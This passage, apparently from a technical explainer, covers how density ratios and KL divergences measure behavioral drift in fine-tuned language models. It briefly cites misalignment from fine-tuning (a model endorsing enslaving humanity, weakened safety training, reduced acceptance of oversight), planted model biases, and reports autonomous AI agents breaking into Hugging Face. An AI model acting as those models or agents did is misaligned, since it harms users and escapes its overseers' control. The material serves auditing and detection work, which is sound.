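# How reliably density ratio estimates measure behavioral drift in fine-tuned language models

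## What behavioral drift is and what a density ratio says about it

A language model is a computer program that generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given a prompt, it computes a probability for every possible next token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, and adds it to the text, repeating until it draws a special end marker. Because each draw has a probability, so does the complete response. For any fixed prompt, the model therefore defines a probability distribution over all the responses it could produce, and a user who asks the same question twice gets two draws from that distribution.

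Fine-tuning is further training of a model that already works, usually on far less data than the original training. Developers fine-tune models to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, and businesses fine-tune them for jobs like customer service. Fine-tuning adjusts parameters that the model uses for every prompt, so training on one subject can change responses on another. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) describes two cases. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure computer code, and it then said that AI should enslave humanity when asked unrelated questions. Qi and colleagues weakened a model's safety training by fine-tuning it on entirely benign data.

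Behavioral drift is the change that fine-tuning causes in a model's distribution of responses to a stated set of prompts. It is measured against the reference model, which is the model before fine-tuning. The term covers good and bad changes, whether intended or not, from a new way of greeting the user to a new willingness to help with a crime. Kaplan's term "disposition drift" is narrower and covers only changes in stable tendencies, such as refusing dangerous requests or accepting shutdown.

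### The density ratio and its logarithm

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the reference model gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ft}}(y \mid x)$ the same probability after fine-tuning. The density ratio is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

A ratio of 3 means that fine-tuning tripled the response's probability. Multiplying the reference model's probability for each response by its ratio gives the fine-tuned model's probabilities exactly, except for responses to which the reference model gives zero probability, where the ratio is undefined.

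The ratio can also be used to estimate averages for the fine-tuned model from the reference model's responses. For example, someone who has only the reference model's responses to a request can estimate how often the fine-tuned model would refuse it by counting each refusal as its ratio instead of as 1, then averaging over all the responses. In expectation, this average equals the fine-tuned model's refusal rate. The method is called importance weighting. *Trajectory Density Ratios under Weak Support* (Chen, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) surveys the ratio's use in fields from chemistry to climate science, and argues that it is the only quantity that lets a single estimate answer every question of this kind.

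In practice people work with the logarithm, the log-ratio, because responses come one token at a time. By the chain rule of probability, a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each one conditional on the prompt and on the tokens before it, with the end marker as a last token. Dividing one model's product by the other's and taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

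$$\log r(x,y) = \sum_{t} \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y_t \mid c_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid c_t)},$$

where $c_t$ is the prompt $x$ followed by the tokens before token $t$, written $y_{<t}$.

If a response has three tokens with log-ratios of 0.10, −0.30 and 0.60, and its end marker has a log-ratio of 0.05, the sum is 0.45. Since $e^{0.45}$ is about 1.57, the whole response has become about 1.57 times as likely, even though its second token has become less likely. The end marker's term matters because a model that has only learned to stop sooner differs from its reference there.

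A response's log-ratio is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios, so ratios for long responses can be extreme. A log-ratio of 0.02 means that a token has become about 2 percent more likely. If all 500 tokens in a response have that log-ratio, the sum is 10, and the response has become about 22,000 times as likely. In practice, positive and negative log-ratios partly cancel, but the ratio for a whole response can still differ by a factor of hundreds from the ratio for one token given those before it, even when both compare the same two models.

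### Four summaries of one change

A prompt has too many possible responses for anyone to list the ratio for each one. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) note that Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and that users often sample 250 tokens at a time. That makes roughly $10^{1277}$ possible responses to one prompt. Researchers therefore summarize the ratios in a single number, and four such numbers are common.

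- Reverse KL, written $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ft}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$, is the average log-ratio over the fine-tuned model's own responses. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat.
- Forward KL, written $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ft}})$, is the average of the opposite log-ratio, $-\log r$, over the reference model's responses.
- Chi-squared divergence is the variance of $r$ over the reference model's responses. Since $r$ averages exactly 1 there, this equals the average of $r^2$ minus 1.
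- Total variation is the largest difference in probability that the two models give to any one set of responses. It lies between 0 and 1, and equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability.

As an example, suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The ratios of fine-tuned to reference probability are 0.833, 0.667 and 3, and the log-ratios are −0.1823, −0.4055 and 1.0986. Reverse KL weights the log-ratios by the fine-tuned probabilities, which gives 0.5 × (−0.1823) + 0.2 × (−0.4055) + 0.3 × 1.0986 = 0.157 nats. Forward KL flips the signs and weights by the reference probabilities, which gives 0.6 × 0.1823 + 0.3 × 0.4055 − 0.1 × 1.0986 = 0.121 nats. Total variation is 0.2, which equals the increase in C's probability. Chi-squared is 0.45, of which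 C contributes 0.1 × (3 − 1)² = 0.4.

These values sit fairly close together because the change is mild. Two harsher changes pull them apart.

| Change | Reference (A, B, C) | Fine-tuned (A, B, C) | Reverse KL | Forward KL | Total variation | Chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.157 | 0.121 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| A rare response becomes common | 0.69, 0.3, 0.01 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.778 | 0.310 | 0.29 | 8.50 |
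| A common response becomes rare | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.89, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.317 | 0.784 | 0.29 | 0.42 |

Reverse KL grows most when the fine-tuned model often gives responses that the reference model hardly ever gave, and forward KL when fine-tuning has nearly eliminated something the reference model used to do. Chi-squared squares the ratio, so one large ratio can dominate the total. When C goes from 1 percent to 30 percent, it accounts for 8.41 of the 8.50. But chi-squared increases very little when responses become rarer. A response that disappears adds no more than its old probability, which is why the last row has a lower chi-squared than the mild example despite a much larger shift.

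Total variation depends only on how much probability moved, so it is the same in both harsher cases. It also limits how well anyone can tell the two models apart from a single response. If each model was equally likely to have written the response, the chance of guessing the right one is at most (1 + 0.2)/2, or 60 percent, in the example.

Published "KL" figures are calculated in different directions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward responses that people rate highly, normally penalizes reverse KL. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) uses forward KL, with the human distribution first, to measure how far a model's language has moved from human language. If a reader compares two such figures without checking the order, a difference like that between 0.317 and 0.784 may reflect only the direction of the calculation.

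Practitioners usually estimate reverse KL by sampling responses from the fine-tuned model and averaging their log-ratios. The estimate is right on average, but Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) point out in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* that it can be negative, although the true value never is. In the three-response example, A and B both have negative log-ratios, so an estimate from a single sampled response would be negative 70 percent of the time.

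### Drift over which prompts

To extend the divergence from one prompt to a set, researchers compute it for each prompt and average, so the result depends on which prompts are in the set. Sullivan and Koller's definition is an expected KL over prompts from a stated distribution because, they reason, a model has no control over what people ask it. They compare it to a measure of forgetting by Shenfeld and colleagues, who average the KL from the original model to the fine-tuned one over prompts from a particular task.

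The choice of prompts sometimes matters less than one would guess. Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama 3 model on computer code and then had it continue passages from Wikipedia. Their statistical test detected the change more than half the time after one pass through the training data, which took only 42 optimization steps.

A small average change can also matter a great deal, because averages dilute concentrated changes. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested fine-tuned models on seven dimensions of alignment. The overall score did not move, but self-interest and acceptance of human oversight shifted clearly. KL is also an average, so a shift of 5 nats on one prompt in a thousand, with no change elsewhere, comes to 0.005 nats over the set.

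A report of drift has to state the model's settings as well as the prompt. Kaplan fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, a model that can reason step by step before answering, on medical advice with a varying share of subtly harmful items. With reasoning on, its answers looked like those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share reached 90 percent. With reasoning off, the same parameters produced steadily worse answers as the share rose. Neither result is the model's true drift, because each holds only for its reasoning setting.

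A finding of "no change" has the same limit. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied a test of equal output distributions to unofficial resellers of model access. It cautions that passing does not certify that a reseller's service is faithful, because the test covers only the samples it evaluated.

### Who can compute the ratio, and who has to learn it

Known-probability access means that both models' token probabilities can be computed. An evaluator with this access can calculate the density ratio for a response directly, by running the response through each model and adding up the log-ratios of the token probabilities to get the log of the density ratio. A developer who has kept the old model has this access, as does anyone with both models' openly released parameters.

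Reasoning models complicate even this case. Sullivan and Koller write the probability of an answer as a sum over every chain of reasoning that could have led to it. We can compute the ratio for a particular chain and its answer together, but the ratio for the answer alone requires a sum that is infeasible to compute in full. The KL for chains and answers together is never smaller than the KL for answers alone, so a large joint KL may come from a model that words its reasoning differently but gives the same answers as before.

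With text-only access, an evaluator sees only sampled responses and has to estimate the ratio from samples of both models. A density ratio estimator does this, often by training a classifier to tell the models' outputs apart.

Most people outside the developer are in or near this position. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) reports that internal teams usually may see everything, while external researchers often query the deployed system. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, likewise find that external evaluators often get only the model's outputs, and they class log-probabilities as deeper, "grey-box" access. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), the developer largely decides how much access an auditor gets. Auditors may not even get text from the model. After autonomous OpenAI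 agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in 2026, the three researchers who carried out the only external investigation could not query the main model involved, according to Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*.

Ordinary users reach models through an API, which accepts prompts and returns responses, sometimes with a few log-probabilities. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent requests to every endpoint on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers. Of the 710 endpoints that responded, 164 (23 percent) returned log-probabilities, and only for the 5 to 20 most likely tokens at each position. If a response contains a token outside that list, the sum of its log-probabilities is missing a term.

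Closed models have tended to offer less access to log-probabilities. In the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user quotes the error message for OpenAI's GPT-5 series: log-probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models". The Chinese edition of Anthropic's compatibility guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the log-probability field as always empty. A developer who posted *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* on Google's forum got no log-probabilities from Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, though the older Gemini 2.5 Flash had returned them.

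In a middle case, an auditor can run the reference model but can only sample text from the API. The auditor can then compute the denominator of each ratio, which is the reference model's probability, but not the numerator. *DiFR* (2025) describes a test by Zhu and colleagues for this case. The auditor takes one response from the API and typically 100 from the reference model, then uses the reference model's probabilities to rank the API's response among them. If the two models are the same, the ranks are spread evenly.

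### Detecting a change, measuring it, finding what it is

Three tasks go under the name of drift measurement, and success at one says little about the others.

Detecting a change means deciding only whether one occurred. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) treats this as a sequential hypothesis test, which checks the evidence as responses arrive and controls the rate of false alarms, with an adjustable tolerance for changes too small to matter. Detection is the easiest task because any difference is enough. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", look at the log-probabilities of one output token, and can detect as little as one step of fine-tuning. Their method doesn't show what changed, or even whether the change was to the model or only to the hardware and software that run it.

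Measuring the size of a change is harder, because every response has to be weighted correctly, including rare ones. In the table's second row, C has a probability of 1 percent under the reference model. A sample of 100 reference responses has a 37 percent chance of containing no C, and a chi-squared estimate from such a sample misses nearly all of the 8.50. Some distances also can't be compared with each other. Gao and colleagues use a distance based on how often two responses have the same token in the same position, but it can be zero for distributions that differ, and it can't be converted into nats.

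No single number can identify what changed in a model's behavior. If fine-tuning makes a model open every response with a word to which the reference model gave a probability of 1 percent, that change alone adds 4.6 nats of reverse KL. If instead the model's rate of compliance with a harmful request rises twentyfold, from 0.1 percent to 2 percent, and nothing else changes, the reverse KL is 0.04 nats.

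Individual density ratios contain information that their average loses. Model diffing is the search for unexpected differences between two models. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) motivate it in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* by noting that standard evaluations test only what their designers thought of. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) do it with logits, the raw scores that a model converts into token probabilities. They run both models over ordinary web text, note which tokens fine-tuning boosted most at each position, and count which tokens recur. A model fine-tuned on documents about baking may favor "cake" in passages that have nothing to do with food. On models with deliberately planted biases, one such pass, which needed the logits of both models, found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

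## How density ratios are learned from samples

An evaluator with text-only access has a collection of responses from each model but no probabilities. Density ratio estimators learn the ratio between the two models' probabilities directly from these collections, instead of estimating each distribution separately and dividing. Counting responses can't give usable estimates of the distributions, because long responses almost never repeat. A separate probability model could be fitted to each collection, but Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2012) point out in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* that dividing by an estimated quantity can magnify its error. For example, if a response's reference probability is 0.002 and the estimate is 0.001, dividing by the estimate doubles the ratio, although the estimate is off by only 0.001.

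### Training a classifier to get the ratio

The most common estimator is a discriminator, a classifier that guesses which model wrote a response. The procedure has five steps.

1. Sample responses from both models to the same prompts. Label the fine-tuned model's responses 1 and the reference model's 0, and set part of each collection aside.
2. Train the classifier on the rest with the logistic loss. Its output for each response is a number $D$ between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the fine-tuned model wrote it. The loss is $-\log D$ for a response with label 1 and $-\log(1-D)$ for one with label 0.
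3. Convert each output into odds, $D/(1-D)$.
4. If the training collections differ in size, multiply the odds by the number of reference responses divided by the number of fine-tuned ones.
5. Average the logarithm of the result over the fine-tuned model's held-out responses. This is the estimate of reverse KL.

Suppose a classifier trained on equal numbers of samples from the base and fine-tuned models outputs $D = 0.8$ for a response. The odds are 0.8/0.2 = 4, so the estimate is that fine-tuning made the response four times as likely, a log-ratio of 1.39 nats.

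The odds equal the density ratio because of where the logistic loss has its minimum. With equal and very large samples, a response $y$ contributes

$$-\pi_{\text{ft}}(y)\log D(y) - \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\log(1-D(y))$$

to the loss. A flexible enough classifier can set $D$ separately for each response, so the minimum is where the derivative with respect to $D(y)$ is zero. That gives $\pi_{\text{ft}}(y)/D(y) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)/(1-D(y))$, and therefore

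$$D^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ft}}(y)+\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad \frac{D^*(y)}{1-D^*(y)} = r(y).$$

Liu (2026), in *Density Ratio Estimation*, proves the same result response by response for a wider class of convex losses.

In the earlier example, fine-tuning changed the probabilities of responses A, B and C from 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. The best possible discriminator outputs 0.455, 0.4 and 0.75 for these responses, and the odds of those outputs are the true ratios, 0.833, 0.667 and 3. Even this discriminator identifies the right model only 60 percent of the time, the maximum possible given the total variation distance between the models, so low accuracy can simply mean that the models are close.

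The correction for sample size follows from Bayes' rule. With $n_{\text{ft}}$ and $n_{\text{ref}}$ training responses, the optimal classifier's odds are $r$ times $n_{\text{ft}}/n_{\text{ref}}$, so step 4 cancels $n_{\text{ft}}/n_{\text{ref}}$ to recover $r$. With 1,000 fine-tuned responses and 3,000 reference responses, an output of 0.8 means a ratio of 12, or a log-ratio of 2.48 nats. Leaving out the correction in this example would lower every log-ratio, and therefore the KL estimate, by 1.10 nats.

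The same classifier can estimate KL divergence in both directions. *Approximate Bayesian Computation via Classification* (Wang, Kaji and Rockova, 2022) averages the log-odds over one sample for one direction, and the negative log-odds over the other sample for the other. Both averages use the samples that trained the classifier, and the paper's proof that the estimate converges requires a limit on the classifier's complexity.

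If the classifier is a large neural network, it is safer to estimate KL on held-out text. *Unified Perspective on Probability Divergence via Maximum Likelihood Density Ratio Estimation* (2022) describes an extreme form of overfitting in which the estimated ratio collapses into spikes on the training points even though the two distributions overlap. A classifier that had memorized its training responses would output nearly 1 for every one that came from the fine-tuned model, and averaging the log ratios over those responses would give a large KL even if the two models were identical.

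### Fitting the ratio without a classifier

Two other methods fit an estimate $\hat r$ of the ratio directly. Below, $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ft}}$ and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}$ are averages over the fine-tuned and reference models' responses.

The Kullback–Leibler importance estimation procedure (KLIEP) multiplies the reference distribution by $\hat r$ and brings the product as close as possible, in KL, to the fine-tuned distribution. That KL is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ft}}[\log r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ft}}[\log \hat r]$. The first term does not depend on $\hat r$, which leaves

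$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}_{\text{ft}}[\log \hat r] \quad \text{subject to } \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\hat r] = 1 \text{ and } \hat r \ge 0.$$

Without the constraint on the average, raising $\hat r$ everywhere would improve the score without limit. An equivalent version drops the constraint and minimizes $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\hat r] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ft}}[\log \hat r]$. *A Unified Framework for Multi-distribution Density Ratio Estimation* (2021) extends this version to more than two distributions.

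Least-squares importance fitting (LSIF), which Kanamori, Hido and Sugiyama (2009) introduced in *A Least-squares Approach to Direct Importance Estimation*, minimizes the squared error instead:

$$\tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[(\hat r - r)^2\big] = \tfrac12\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\hat r^2] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ft}}[\hat r] + \text{constant}.$$

Weighting reference responses by $r$ gives averages for the fine-tuned model, so $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[\hat r\, r] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ft}}[\hat r]$, which removes the unknown $r$ from the middle term. Both remaining averages can be estimated from samples alone.

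Kanamori and colleagues build $\hat r$ as a weighted sum of bell-shaped functions, called Gaussian kernels, centered on up to 100 samples from the numerator distribution. To use this on text, an evaluator first has to turn each response into a vector. LSIF requires the weights to be nonnegative. The unconstrained version, uLSIF, ignores that requirement during fitting, penalizes large weights, and sets any negative ones to zero afterwards. The weights before that last step are

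$$(\hat H + \lambda I)^{-1}\hat h,$$

where $\hat h$ contains each kernel's average over the fine-tuned responses, $\hat H$ contains the average product of each pair of kernels over the reference responses, $\lambda$ sets the penalty and $I$ is the identity matrix. A computer gets the answer by solving one set of linear equations. The answer does depend on the width of the kernels. On one-dimensional data with a known ratio, a width of 0.1 gave an estimate with sharp false peaks and a width of 1.0 smoothed the true peak away. Cross-validation, which scores each width on samples left out of the fit, chose 0.3.

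### What the methods have in common

Sugiyama and colleagues showed that the classifier, KLIEP and LSIF all minimize the same kind of quantity, a Bregman divergence. Take any strictly convex function $h$ and draw its tangent at $\hat r$. The Bregman divergence is the gap between the curve and the tangent at the true ratio $r$, and it is zero only if $\hat r = r$. Averaged over reference responses, it is

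$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[h(r) - h(\hat r) - h'(\hat r)(r-\hat r)\big].$$

Dropping the term that does not depend on $\hat r$, and replacing $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r\,h'(\hat r)]$ with $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ft}}[h'(\hat r)]$, leaves an objective that can be computed from samples:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[\hat r\,h'(\hat r) - h(\hat r)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ft}}\big[h'(\hat r)\big].$$

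Each method corresponds to a choice of $h$. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, every choice leads to the true ratio. In practice the fit is imperfect, and $h$ determines which errors raise the loss most. In the earlier example, C rises from 1 to 30 percent, a ratio of 30, while A falls from 69 to 50 percent, a ratio of 0.725. The table shows how much each loss increases if the estimated ratio for either C or A is half its true value.

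| Method | $h(t)$ | Halving A's ratio | Halving C's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier with logistic loss | $t\log t - (1+t)\log(1+t)$ | 0.066 | 0.003 |
| KLIEP | $t\log t - t$ | 0.097 | 0.058 |
| LSIF | $t^2/2$ | 0.045 | 1.125 |

The mistake on C barely increases the logistic loss, although it would lower the reverse KL estimate from 0.778 to 0.570 nats. LSIF has the opposite bias. It mainly fits the largest ratios, so the result can depend on a handful of samples.

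Sugiyama and colleagues report that, within a broad class of estimators, logistic regression has the lowest variance in large samples if its form can represent the true ratio exactly. They expect that condition to fail in practice, in which case they prefer KLIEP-style matching. *Preference Optimization by Estimating the Ratio of the Data Distribution* (2025) trains language models on human preferences with a family of functions $h$ that runs smoothly from KLIEP to LSIF, which allows compromises between the two. *BSO* (2026) applies the Bregman framework to safety training.

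### A lower bound on KL from any score

If the goal is only the KL, the estimator does not have to produce a valid ratio at all. Let $T$ be any function that gives each response a score, provided that the average of $e^T$ over reference responses is finite. The Donsker–Varadhan formula states that

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ft}}\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{ft}}[T] - \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^{T}].$$

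The proof uses a new distribution, $\pi_T$, formed by multiplying each reference probability by $e^T$ and dividing by $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^T]$ so that the results add up to 1. Substituting $\pi_T$ into the definition of KL shows that the right-hand side equals $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ft}}\|\pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ft}}\|\pi_T)$, and the subtracted KL is never negative. The bound is exact when $T$ is the log-ratio plus any constant. KLIEP maximizes the same bound, since its constraint makes the term $\log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[e^T]$ equal to $\log 1 = 0$.

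In the mild three-response example, the true reverse KL is 0.157 nats. If an overconfident discriminator doubles every log-ratio, averaging its log-odds gives 0.315 nats, twice the true value. The Donsker–Varadhan formula gives −0.057, which is a valid lower bound but useless because KL divergence is never negative. If the discriminator halves every log-ratio, averaging gives 0.079 and the formula gives 0.113. Omitting the sample-size correction doesn't affect the formula's result, because it shifts every score by the same constant, which changes both terms equally and cancels out.

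The guarantee holds for exact averages, but an evaluator has only sample averages. The logarithm of a sample mean is too low on average, which raises the estimated bound, sometimes above the true KL. Tuning $T$ on the same samples raises it further. A few very large values of $e^T$ can also dominate the mean, and the number of samples needed to estimate the mean reliably can then grow exponentially with the KL.

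### Keeping the ratio bounded

Yamada, Suzuki and colleagues (2011), in *Relative Density-Ratio Estimation for Robust Distribution Comparison*, deal with extreme ratios by changing the denominator. Their relative density ratio compares the fine-tuned model with a mixture of both models:

$$r_\alpha = \frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}}{\alpha\,\pi_{\text{ft}} + (1-\alpha)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}}, \qquad 0 \le \alpha < 1.$$

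If $\alpha$ is above zero, $r_\alpha$ cannot exceed $1/\alpha$, because its denominator includes $\alpha$ times the numerator. Yamada and colleagues estimate $r_\alpha$ with a small change to uLSIF's equations. They also prove that the error of a divergence estimate built on uLSIF depends on the largest value of the ratio, so capping the ratio helps. In tests with 300 samples from each of two simple distributions, the estimates generally improved as $\alpha$ rose from 0 to 0.95.

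A discriminator trained on equal numbers of samples from each distribution already computes a relative density ratio. At $\alpha = 1/2$, this ratio is exactly $2D$, where $D$ is the discriminator's output. The estimate becomes unstable only when the evaluator converts $D$ into the odds $D/(1-D)$.

The cap makes large changes hard to tell apart. With $\alpha = 0.1$, a true ratio of 30 becomes 7.7, a ratio of 1,000 becomes 9.91, and a ratio of 22,000 becomes 9.996. The formula can be inverted to recover the true ratio, but a 1 percent error in $r_\alpha$ is enough to confuse the last two. The relative ratios also don't work as importance weights for the reference model's responses, because they reweight samples from the mixture.

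Yamada and colleagues summarize the relative ratios with a relative Pearson divergence, which is half the variance of $r_\alpha$ under the mixture. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, so it can still be used to detect a change. But it measures distance from a mixture that already contains the fine-tuned model, so it cannot be read as a KL or chi-squared divergence from the reference model. In the example where C rises from 1 to 30 percent, the ordinary Pearson divergence is 4.25, half the chi-squared value. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the relative divergence is 0.91, and it cannot exceed 4.5 for any pair of models.

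### Prompts and prefixes

Language adds two conditions that the general theory takes for granted. One is that both models must answer the same prompts, in the same proportions. A classifier that reads a prompt and a response together estimates

$$\frac{p_{\text{ft}}(x)\,\pi_{\text{ft}}(y\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

where $p_{\text{ft}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the proportions in which the two collections contain each prompt. If the proportions match, they cancel. Suppose instead that someone compares usage logs from two identical models, and 60 percent of one log but only 30 percent of the other is about programming. The classifier will correctly find programming responses twice as common in the first log, and the estimated drift between the identical models will be 0.19 nats.

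Hiding the prompts from the classifier does not help, because the responses still reveal their topic, and it prevents the classifier from detecting some changes in behavior. For example, if a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly and half the correct answers are yes, fine-tuning could make it answer every question wrongly without changing how often it answers yes. A classifier that sees only the answers could not detect this change.

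The second condition applies to anyone who wants token-level ratios. It is tempting to show a classifier the text so far, called the prefix, together with the next token, and read its odds as the ratio for that token. Chen and colleagues warn that these odds contain the joint ratio for prefix and token. With $s$ for the prefix and $v$ for the next token,

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(s, v)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s, v)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{ft}}(v \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v \mid s)}.$$

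Only the last factor belongs in the sum that gives a response's log-ratio. Suppose fine-tuning makes a model open with "Certainly" 40 percent of the time instead of 10 percent, and changes nothing after that word. The true log-ratio of a 50-token response with this opening is $\log 4$, or 1.39 nats. But "Certainly" is in every later prefix, so a perfect joint classifier outputs 0.8 at all 50 positions, and its log-odds add up to 69 nats.

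An evaluator can fix this by also estimating the prefix ratio and dividing it out. Alternatively, both models can continue the same prefixes, which makes the prefix ratio 1. For reverse KL, those prefixes should come from the fine-tuned model's responses, because reverse KL is an average over those responses. With either method, errors in the token log-ratios add up. Chen and colleagues note that taking logarithms does not by itself make these errors cancel. An error of 0.01 nats per token in the same direction adds up to 5 nats over 500 tokens.

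### Why good classification does not give calibrated odds

A classifier is calibrated if its outputs match observed frequencies. With equal numbers of samples from each model, 80 percent of the responses that get $D = 0.8$ should come from the fine-tuned model. A classifier can be accurate without being calibrated, because accuracy depends only on whether $D$ falls on the right side of 0.5. For example, squaring the odds $D/(1-D)$ for every response changes no decision and preserves the ranking of responses, but it raises an output of 0.8 to 0.94, raises the corresponding ratio from 4 to 16, and doubles the KL estimate. Chen and colleagues therefore hold that a classifier's score can be used as a ratio only after separate calibration checks.

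The logistic loss penalizes bad calibration, but only weakly where the models differ most. Gutmann, Kleinegesse and Rhodes (2022), in *Statistical applications of contrastive learning*, explain that when two distributions are very different, many decision boundaries separate them about equally well, so the classifier needs to learn little about either. They compared bell-shaped distributions in 10 dimensions and found that the loss became flatter around its minimum as the distributions moved apart, which means that quite different ratios can have almost the same loss. Staged estimators address this by splitting one large difference into several small ones.

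A calibrated classifier can still underestimate drift. With equal numbers of samples from the two models, a classifier that outputs 0.5 for every response is perfectly calibrated but gives a drift estimate of zero. More generally, a calibrated classifier's odds at a given score equal the rate at which the fine-tuned model's responses receive that score, divided by the rate at which the reference model's do. The average logarithm of these odds is therefore the KL divergence between the two score distributions, which can be smaller than the KL divergence between the models but not larger.

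Some checks on an estimated ratio don't require knowing the true one. Any true ratio averages 1 over reference responses, and importance weighting with it reproduces every average for the fine-tuned model. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, impose these two conditions as constraints during training, but an evaluator can also use them to test a finished estimate. In the mild three-response example, the squared odds average 1.45, so they fail the first test. A constant ratio of 1 passes the first test but fails the second on any behavior that has changed.

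Even the true ratios may not average 1 over a small sample of reference responses. In the case where C rises from 1 to 30 percent, they average about 0.7 over any sample that contains no C.

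## Theory on variance and sample size

The number of responses an evaluator needs depends on whether the density ratio is already known and whether the evaluator averages the ratio or its logarithm. Averaging known log-ratios, which estimates the KL, is easiest, and the number of responses needed grows only modestly with the drift. Importance weighting averages the ratios themselves, and the number needed grows exponentially with the KL. Learning an unknown ratio from samples is harder still, because the number needed also grows exponentially and the evaluator has no exact ratios to work from.

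### Averaging known log-ratios

An evaluator who can compute both models' probabilities can sample $N$ responses from the fine-tuned model, calculate the exact log-ratio for each and average them. The standard error of this average is the standard deviation of the log-ratios divided by $\sqrt{N}$. If the log-ratios have a standard deviation of 3 nats, 900 responses give a standard error of 0.1 nats.

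McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, give a guarantee for averages of log-probabilities that carries over to log-ratios. If every value lies in a range of width $F$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the average of $N$ independent samples differs from the true mean by at most

$$F\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

With a range of 100 nats and 10,000 responses, the error is at most 1.4 nats at 95 percent confidence. This bound is proportional to the range in nats, so a ratio of $e^{50}$ counts only as 50. The range is finite if responses have a maximum length and both models give every token at least some minimum probability.

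### Averaging known ratios

The ratio's variance over the reference model's responses is the chi-squared divergence, so the average of $n$ ratios has variance $\chi^2/n$. Song and Ermon (2019), in *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators*, prove that this variance is at least $(e^{\mathrm{KL}}-1)/n$, where KL is the reverse KL. The proof takes one line:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[r^2] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ft}}[r] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{ft}}[e^{\log r}] \ge e^{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ft}}[\log r]} = e^{\mathrm{KL}}.$$

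The first step uses importance weighting, and the inequality follows from Jensen's inequality because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. The true variance can be much higher than this bound. In the earlier example, where response C rises from 1 to 30 percent, the KL of 0.778 nats guarantees a chi-squared of at least 1.18, but the actual value is 8.50.

A few rare but enormous errors can give an estimate high variance even if it is usually accurate. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, therefore study the typical error. They show that roughly $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ responses are necessary and sufficient to keep this error small if the log-ratios of the fine-tuned model's responses cluster around their average.

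The density ratio averages 1 over the reference model's responses, but almost all of that average comes from responses that the fine-tuned model typically writes. Those have ratios of around $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, and the reference model writes one of them only about once in $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$ tries. A much smaller sample probably contains none of them, so its ratios average close to 0 instead of 1.

In the precise version, $f$ is the quantity that the evaluator wants to average, scaled so that $f^2$ averages at most 1 over the fine-tuned model's responses. With $n = e^{\mathrm{KL}+t}$ reference responses, the expected absolute error is at most

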